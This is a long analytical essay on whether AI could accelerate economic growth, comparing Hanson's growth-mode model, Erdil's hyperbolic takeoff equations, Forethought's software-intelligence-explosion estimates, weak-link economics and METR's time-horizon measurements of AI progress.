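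| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The value of a came out at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Farming's weight therefore rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three farming doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, or 68 industry doubling times. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return.

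His main finding was that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In the CES version, output rose about 480-fold under hunting, 190-fold under farming and at least 590-fold under industry by 2000. Output grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming.

Both versions fit the data to within 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has three, so we should expect a closer fit. A commenter on Erdil's essay *Phase transitions and AGI* guessed that histories simulated from Roodman's model would look about as much like sums of exponentials as real history does.

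The CES version, which Hanson preferred, also includes a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, which nobody has observed. If industry became the larger component in 2020, the world economy should now be growing by almost 6% a year, about twice its actual rate.

### A doubling time measured in days

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed growth up by about as much as an earlier one had. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speedups of 246 and 144 gives nine and sixteen days. In the final version of the paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

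If the next speed-up equals the last one, the next doubling time is industry's doubling time squared, divided by farming's. If industry's doubling time is off by some factor, the forecast is therefore off by the square of that factor. Raising industry's doubling time from 6.3 to 15 years, the figure from the plain sum, lengthens the forecast doubling time from 16 days to 90.

Every row of the table except the one for the four-term sum shows another change to the CES version. All the ranges come from the speed-ups between hunting and industry.

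| Assumption | Earlier speed-ups | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's CES figures | 144 and 246 times | 9–16 days |
| Industry doubles every 15 years | 61 and 246 times | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Industry doubles every 23 years (3% growth) | 40 and 246 times | 5 weeks to 7 months |
| Four-term sum, with the extra 58-year mode | 4, 15 and 267 times | 3 weeks to 4 years |
| Hunting began in 200,000 BCE | 24 and 144 times | 16 days to 3 months |
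| Farming left out | 36,000 times | 1.5 hours |

Erdil suggests the later date for hunting because researchers still disagree about how many people lived then. The last row shows how much the forecast depends on the list of modes, though nobody would actually leave out farming. The extra mode matters almost as much. It moves the upper end of the range from 16 days to four years, although the CES version's total squared error is only 8.5% smaller than the four-term sum's.

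Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the model and the prehistoric data. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), from the same month, used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. By April 2000 he had shortened the expected doubling time to weeks, which he called "a fantastic and radical prediction, to be sure".

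The date is even less certain than the speed. If industry multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did, the CES version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. If each component's growth is counted only while that component is the largest, the date becomes 2067 or 2075. Hanson also refitted both versions to data up to 1900. The four-term sum then predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise because it placed the industrial transition about forty years too late.

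Erdil used the number of doublings in each growth mode to estimate the chance of another transition. He took 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming, assumed ten so far for industry, and treated the length of a mode as random. With an exponential distribution, which makes very long modes rare, the chance of a transition within the next five doublings, or about a century at the present pace, is 29%, and the median wait is about 11 more doublings. With a Pareto distribution, which makes very long modes much more common, the chance is 10% and the median wait is about 175 more doublings. Erdil prefers the exponential because growth on the scale the Pareto allows would probably exceed physical limits, but two observations are too few to settle the choice.

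### Animal brains as an earlier mode

Hanson looked for a third speed-up in the fossil record. Since animals became common about 550 million years ago, the body mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, or sixteen times in all. While humans lived by hunting, their population grew about 150 times as fast as the largest brain had, an increase close in size to the other two speed-ups.

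Including brain size makes the pattern look more regular, but it means comparing the size of one animal's brain with the number of people alive. Hanson acknowledged that brain size doesn't translate directly into output. He included it because human economic growth apparently couldn't begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson extended the series to perhaps five eras by adding the expansion of the universe before animals, and called the two earliest eras very speculative. He put the speed-ups at 60 to 250 times and said that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. Using the CES version's doubling time of 6.3 years instead gives roughly a week to a month.

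The article counts nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. If industry lasts about as many doublings as hunting and farming did, the next transition is overdue. If it lasts sixteen, as brain growth did, the transition is due by about 2075. Including brain growth as a stage therefore has a large effect on the predicted date but little effect on the predicted speed.

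Hanson later complained that the published opening was too bold. It said he expected a change more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions, but his last draft had said only that an equally dramatic change "may" follow.

### How much warning would there be?

On a single hyperbola, the growth rate depends on size, so the early record contains some information about later speeds. Within a growth mode, the rate is constant, so a longer record only measures that rate more precisely. Someone in 1 CE with perfect figures for the previous four thousand years would have found that output doubled about every 900 years. Those figures would have given no indication of whether output would one day double every 15 years. If Hanson is right, slow growth is not evidence for or against a later jump.

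Roodman points out that in Hanson's equations every mode was already present two million years ago but too small to measure. This can't be literally true. Before about 23,600 BCE, the farming term of the four-term sum is less than the output needed to support one person, and at the start of the series it is about 10^−690 of that amount. Each mode must have begun at some point, and the equations don't include whatever began it.

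Hanson offers two possible explanations. A new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or people might discover modes by chance and have more chances in a larger economy. In both cases growth makes a transition more likely, so the size of the economy could help to predict when one will come, but not how fast the new mode would be.

A new mode might also be visible in a small part of the economy before it affects the total. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But Hanson notes that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and nearly all slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them. In 1750 it would have been hard to know that science was an exception. Erdil adds that in 1400 industry wasn't growing unusually fast.

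A very fast growth mode would leave people little time to notice it before it became a large part of the economy. By simple arithmetic, a mode that started with enough output to support one person and doubled every 2.3 weeks would match the world output of 2019 within about 20 months. It would go from 1% of that output to all of it in the last 15 weeks. Hanson's illustration uses the same doubling time but makes the transition as gradual as the industrial one. In his illustration, growth first becomes noticeably faster in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

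Roodman also observes that an endless series of such modes would end in a singularity, even though growth within each mode is only exponential. If every mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last, each takes 1/150 as long as the one before, so the total time is finite. Over many modes, the growth rate would rise with size roughly as it does on a hyperbola with a B of 0.9. The two models therefore differ less over the very long run than they do between transitions. Hanson doesn't expect an endless series, and thinks growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

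### Extrapolating from two or three transitions

If we leave out brains, the forecast of the next speed-up rests on two earlier ones. Suppose the logarithms of speed-ups follow a normal distribution. The two observed speed-ups, of 60 and 250 times, then give an 80% range of about 3 to 5,500 times for the next one. With a current doubling time of 15 years, that range puts the next doubling time between one day and five and a half years. Even this range assumes that the next transition is the same kind of event as the last two.

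We have little reason to think that all the transitions had the same kind of cause. Natural selection enlarged brains. Domesticating plants and animals let the same land feed more people. Hanson tentatively suggests that networks of scientific specialists drove industry. None of these mechanisms explains why growth would speed up by a factor of about 100 rather than 5 or 10,000.

Hanson separately argues that machines with human-level intelligence would speed up growth, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and factories could produce such machines much faster than people can raise and train workers. But a reader of *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, quoted another of his papers, in which machine intelligence raises growth tenfold, from 4.3% to 45% a year, with output doubling every 18 months. Even one economist's forecasts can thus differ by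 a factor of ten or more, depending on whether he reasons from causes or from the historical pattern.

A commenter on Erdil's essay objected that the word "phase" makes unrelated events look like results of one law. Erdil agreed that there was little evidence but answered that any forecast needs some model, including a forecast that growth will stay as it is. His answer is a good reason to keep a jump to faster growth among the possibilities, but it doesn't justify a particular doubling time. Hanson himself wrote that "we would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", but he also thought it foolish to ignore them.

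Yudkowsky's objection that the choice of cases can settle the answer in advance applies here too. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes someone who dismissed the singularity by grouping it with failed prophecies of a new world, and he calls disputes over which cases to compare "reference class tennis".

Hanson has tried to test the model against prehistory, though he admits that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". He said that it predicts smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. As evidence, he cited findings that people made stone-tipped spears much earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already resembled later farming villages. But a single hyperbola also predicts gradual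 change. And in the CES version, growth doesn't reach even twice the very slow rate of the hunting era until about 7900 BCE, so acceleration that began 100,000 years ago would count against those equations.

Records of more recent growth are better, but they don't clearly support separate modes. Erdil argued that industry came with so many other changes, such as the growth of cities and the fall in birth rates, that it must have been a distinct break. A commenter replied with estimates that the British economy grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. At the earlier rate, the economy doubled about every 115 years, which is far too fast for Hanson's farming mode and far too slow for his industrial one. Erdil agreed that these figures were evidence for a smoother acceleration, and said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

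## If AI takes over AI research, does the slow human phase still set the pace?

While people do AI research, its pace depends on how many researchers there are and how much money and computing power they have. If AI could do the same work, each improvement in AI would add to the research effort. Progress could then depart from its past trend, but records of human research might still show how quickly good ideas run out.

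### Two phases of AI research

Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* expresses the change in two equations. Let f be the resources people put into improving AI and x the output that AI systems produce, both as shares of present gross world product. While people do the research,

dx/dt = s·f^(1+B)

Once AI can replace them,

dx/dt = s·(x + f)^(1+B)

In the human phase, AI's own output doesn't affect how fast it improves, so if people invest the same amount every year, AI output rises by the same amount every year. Once AI joins the research effort, growth becomes hyperbolic. Erdil keeps s and B the same in both phases, so data from human research can help predict the AI phase even if progress in the human phase never accelerates.

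The second equation would restore a kind of feedback that the world economy lost when richer families stopped having more children. Christiano gives two reasons why growth would then be hyperbolic. First, as long as there is unused energy, an automated economy could use its output to build more machines, and so grow exponentially without new technology. If the larger economy also improved its technology, its percentage growth rate would rise. Second, better technology might make growth hyperbolic even without physical expansion, if the returns to research are good.

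Christiano thinks past growth accelerated so much that this is a solid best guess, whether or not history followed an exact hyperbola. He expected AI's efficiency to double about once a year with human researchers, about every six months once AI did most of the work, and faster after that. If each doubling after the six-month one took 71% as long as the one before, as happens when B is 0.5, the six-month doubling and all later ones would fit into about 20 months.

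### Eight months to a singularity

Erdil took B = 0.5 from Roodman's work on economic history and estimated the rate parameter s from the AI industry. He put AI revenue at $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment in 2021 at $100 billion. As shares of a world economy of about $100 trillion, investment (f) was 0.001 and revenue (x) rose by 0.0001 in a year. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.001^1.5 gives an s of 3.2, which he rounded to 3. Roodman's figure for the whole economy is about 0.05 in the same units, so Erdil's estimate for AI is about 60 times higher.

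Erdil then supposed that AI able to replace people arrived all at once, and that all of gross world product went into improving it. With x starting at 1, the initial growth rate is 300% a year. The formula for the time remaining, 1/(B·g), gives eight months. The first doubling of gross world product takes about 70 days.

He calls this an upper bound on speed because nobody could spend all of world output on AI. The supply of what AI developers need is limited in the short run, so a sudden surge in spending would mostly raise prices. Erdil thinks at most about 10% to 20% of world output could usefully go into AI. His calculation is an upper bound only for the chosen values of s and B, which are very uncertain. The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates s without rounding.

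| Assumption | s | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's figures | 3.2 | 7.6 months |
| Investment was $50 billion | 8.9 | 2.7 months |
| Investment was $200 billion | 1.1 | 21 months |
| Revenue rose by $20 billion in a year | 6.3 | 3.8 months |
| B = 0.4 | 1.6 | 19 months |
| B = 0.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 months |
| 10% of world output goes into AI | 3.2 | 2 years |
| AI research keeps only its 2021 investment and revenue | 3.2 | 16 years |

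The last row shows how much of the speed comes from the assumed large increase in resources. Letting AI replace researchers changes the shape of the curve, but starting from the industry's size in 2021, growth under the same law would still take 16 years to reach the singularity.

The formula also needs revenue and investment figures that cover the same activities. Erdil considered estimating the costs of individual models and put the total cost of GPT-3, an early large language model, at $100 million to $1 billion. A commenter objected that the figure was closer to $20 million. Erdil had relied on a rule that developing a model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. The commenter thought two to three times was realistic, because OpenAI had used small, cheap models to predict the large one's performance. Erdil replied that $20 million seemed to leave little for staff time.

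The dispute doesn't affect the eight-month result, which uses totals for the whole industry, but it reveals a weakness in the method. If GPT-3 earned $200 million in its first year, the formula gives an s of about 60 for a cost of $1 billion, and more than 20,000 for a cost of $20 million. Because the equation assumes increasing returns to investment, a small project with a given income looks far more productive than its industry. Erdil preferred totals for this reason, since a project also benefits from spending elsewhere in the field. But AI revenue depends on sales and adoption as well as research, and its change between two years is a poor measure of how fast AI improves.

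In this model, a longer wait for AI makes the takeoff shorter, because a larger economy can put more into AI. With B = 0.5, an economy four times as large halves the time remaining. When Erdil ran the model with a range of values for each input, the median time to a singularity was about three months. But in those runs, the median world economy was 90 times its 2021 size when AI arrived, and growing that much would take about 150 years at 3% a year. With arrival dates from the forecasting site Metaculus, the median time rose to one year, and half of the results fell between four months and three years.

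### A gradual handover

A sudden switch between the two equations is convenient but unlikely. For a gradual one, Erdil splits the research effort into a part that AI can do and a part that still needs people:

dx/dt = s·(x + f)^(w(1+B))·f^((1−w)(1+B))

Here w, the weight of the work AI can do, is 0 in the human phase and 1 after full automation. If human effort stays constant, growth becomes hyperbolic once w is greater than 1/(1+B), which is two-thirds when B is 0.5. Below that, AI's contribution speeds up research but has diminishing returns.

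Erdil had too little data to estimate how quickly w would rise. In his simulations, the change was usually visible a year or two ahead, and the economy typically grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. He gave a 95% chance that AI would greatly affect economic growth years in advance, but only a 50% chance that world output would double in four years before it first doubled in one, which is Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

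### Software that improves on fixed hardware

Erdil's feedback depends partly on the economy producing more chips and data centres. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without extra hardware, just by finding better algorithms, training methods and data.

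They start with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

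For real research, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If research effort is proportional to the level of software, the growth exponent B equals 1 − 1/r, so an r of 2 corresponds to the B of 0.5 that Erdil used. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI.

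| Field | r | B | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 | 119% |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.09 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 | 0.38 | 77% |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.71 | 61% |

Even the most relevant data, from image recognition, put r anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4, so the evidence doesn't settle whether r is above 1. The image-recognition estimate measures how efficiently a system can be trained, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how little data training needs, so neither measures how efficiently the finished system runs. The other three estimates are for algorithms that don't usually rely on deep learning, the method behind current AI. After allowing for improvements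 the data leave out, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows how much judgement goes into such a guess. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because cheaper training also allows more capable systems. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore. They lower it again to 1.2 because they expect some of the easier improvements to be gone by the time AI can do all the research. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

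If they hadn't doubled r to allow for more capable systems, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. They based that adjustment partly on small machine-learning experiments and partly on studies of human productivity.

### What carries over from human research

The returns to research, r, can carry over from the human phase because r, like B, has no unit of time. It would be the same if human researchers had worked half as fast, so slow human progress doesn't imply that r is low. It depends on how much harder each improvement was to find than the one before.

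The number and speed of researchers would not carry over from the human phase. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only about eight times as fast at first, with a range of 2 to 32. The gain is smaller because copies working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and all of them share the same computers for experiments. In a simple version of their model, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra thinking speed multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose the lower figure of eight partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

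The recent pace of human research still matters because their model starts the AI phase at a multiple of that pace. If software now doubles every three months, an eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to about eleven days. If it now doubled every six months, the AI phase would begin half as fast. The last few years of AI research are therefore relevant to the speed of a takeoff, but the thousands of years of slow economic growth before them are not.

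On Davidson and Houlden's median values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in research labour, and the feedback adds little. With duplicated work and limited experiments taken into account, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before. They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. Faster acceleration would require a higher r.

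Across all their simulations, they find about a 60% chance that software improvements would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact figures. They also assume that people never pause the work to check its safety or understand what the AI has done.

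### When a tenth of the work stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous. The other ten days remain, so the project is only ten times as fast. If only one slow day remained, it would be a hundred times as fast. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole project instead of a computation.

A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. People whose work AI takes over can also move to the remaining tasks. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI does 95% of the tasks, human researchers can put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%. In the 100-day example, the staff could put ten times as much effort into the remaining tenth. If that work divided perfectly among them, it would take one day instead of ten. But extra staff wouldn't help if the ten days were spent waiting for a chemical reaction or a new chip.

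Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks that hold back the total *weak links*. If tasks that account for a share c of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5 and c is 90%, output rises tenfold, as in the 100-day project. The results for other values differ enormously.

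| Share of costs made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so at that value even infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy, and did it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

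Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas allow more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

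In the slower scenario, their three versions of the future look the same for 75 years. In one, AI eventually does everything and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. People couldn't tell from decades of slow growth which future lay ahead, because that depends on how many of the last few tasks AI eventually takes over.

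Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. Past growth rates can't settle that disagreement, because it is about which tasks AI will be able to do, and when.

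### Chips, experiments and the rest of the economy

Erdil's later views give more weight to the rest of the economy. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, though they still expect explosive economic growth. Besiroglu says the term is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. This fits Erdil's 2022 equations better than it may seem, since they include money for chips and factories as well as software.

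Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by about 2045, and Besiroglu expected this somewhat sooner. Besiroglu argued that AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years, each time with roughly a thousandfold more training computation. He thought training computation could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before computing took up a sizeable share of world output, which would allow for only one more such ability if each still needed a thousandfold increase. Patel replied that some recent abilities, such as reasoning, had needed very little extra computation once a good general model existed.

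In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett add that research is harder to automate than it looks, because researchers have to pursue long projects, keep track of a lot of context and work with more than text. AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, so they expect broad automation to create more economic value than automating research alone. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will take over research long before other work. But a company could still use such AI in its own laboratory much sooner than in hospitals and on building sites around the world.

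Chip production is harder to speed up than software. In 2022 Erdil thought human labour was the main bottleneck in chip production, and a commenter objected that labour makes up only 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. He replied that labour can be scarce even when it is a small share of costs. In a standard production formula with a labour share of 25%, sixteen times as many machines with the same workers produce only eight times as much. As more machines are added, output per machine keeps falling, until the factory can't replace machines as fast as they wear out. If AI could supply the missing labour, that limit would disappear, though new factories would still take time to build.

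Software research on existing chips avoids that delay, but researchers still need computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers an objection from Epoch AI, which cites an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, and thinking and computing power had equal weight, even unlimited thinking could speed up software progress to only about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of this limit range from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

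Forethought gives several reasons those estimates may not apply. The estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over time, industries find better ways to use abundant labour, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise research within days or weeks. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can also run twice as many experiments of a given kind.

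A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer such experiments as the largest training runs grew. This is good evidence that the number of very large experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence about what would happen if computing power stopped growing, since total computing power rose throughout that decade.

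A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post imagines AI companies with the same staff but only an abacus for computing. The sceptics' method could lead one to conclude that giving them modern chips would make progress only about four times as fast, which is absurd. But the example mainly discredits the assumption that thinking and computing power have equal weight at the start. When computing power is extremely scarce, it is nearly the whole bottleneck, so the weak-link formula also predicts an enormous gain from adding more.

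Forethought concludes that the limit is probably above 30 times today's speed. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could make training at least 100,000 times as efficient within a year on fixed hardware. Training time might still slow progress, because each new generation of AI can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of building larger systems. But if training runs reached a minimum length, progress could remain fast but couldn't accelerate indefinitely.

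There is little direct evidence on how well thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Davidson has acknowledged that it is very hard to separate the contributions of researchers and computing power when both were growing at the same time. It is also hard to predict from the human phase what would happen if one grew a thousandfold while the other stayed the same, because that has never happened.

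## Do measurements of AI progress show acceleration?

If AI is already speeding up its own development, its measured abilities should be growing at a rising rate. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

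### How METR measures a time horizon

METR sets out the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

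where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about 36% of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

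The tasks have clear goals and results that a computer can score, and the people METR times are new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for both the old and new sets (METR 2026).

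| Models released | 170 old tasks | 228 new tasks | Yearly growth on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 figure for the new tasks relies on old estimates for models from before 2023. Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Using METR's results up to April 2026, Poleg estimates about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

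METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few tasks in its set are that hard for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, so a single result this uncertain can't show that growth has recently sped up.

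In November 2026 METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

### A hyperbola, a step or a different ruler

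A shorter recent doubling time may mean that growth is hyperbolic, in which case doubling times will keep getting shorter. It may also mean that growth switched once to a faster exponential, as in Hanson's growth modes. Or the tasks and methods may have changed while the underlying trend stayed the same.

METR's change of tasks alone had a large effect on measured growth. GPT-5 came out 29 months after the first version of GPT-4. Between those two models, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on the new tasks, doubling every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

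The estimated doubling time also depends on the dates chosen. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. METR's figure on the old tasks for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days, shorter than either. Strong models released after August may explain the difference, but a trend that a few releases can change this much is poor evidence of continuing acceleration.

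Errors in the human times can change the estimated horizons a lot without changing the doubling time much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks that few people tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon equally doesn't affect how fast they double. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would be too low.

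A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Leading models covered most of the easier stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, so the time horizon may overstate their progress in those years. But the faster growth of 2025 came on the harder stretch, where the time horizon would understate progress, so this unevenness can't explain why the doubling time fell that year.

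METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola, using models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that the exponential accounted for 98% of the variation. The comparison came too early to include most of the models behind the recent short doubling times.

To rule out a change in measurement as the cause of the break, METR would need to run old and new models on the same tasks, with people timed on all of them, and see whether the break remained. Distinguishing hyperbolic growth from a one-time speedup would take about two more years of results, and tasks long enough to measure them. Suppose the horizon doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After a year, the horizon would be 31% higher than if every doubling took four months, a difference well within the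 error for a single model. After two years, it would be 6.5 times as high as with a constant doubling time.

### Epoch's index since 2024

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests into one scale and can help show whether the break was real. In its post on faster progress, Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Because both measures sped up at around the same time, a change in METR's tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

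The index has since risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. Steady exponential growth of the horizon would therefore appear as a straight line on the index, and hyperbolic growth as a curve that bends upwards. So far the index looks more like a single step than a hyperbola.

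Even the step may partly reflect which company was ahead. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in a November 2026 comment that the 2024 break was a break in OpenAI's own progress, which then put the company in the lead. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled, and neither company has yet sped up a second time.

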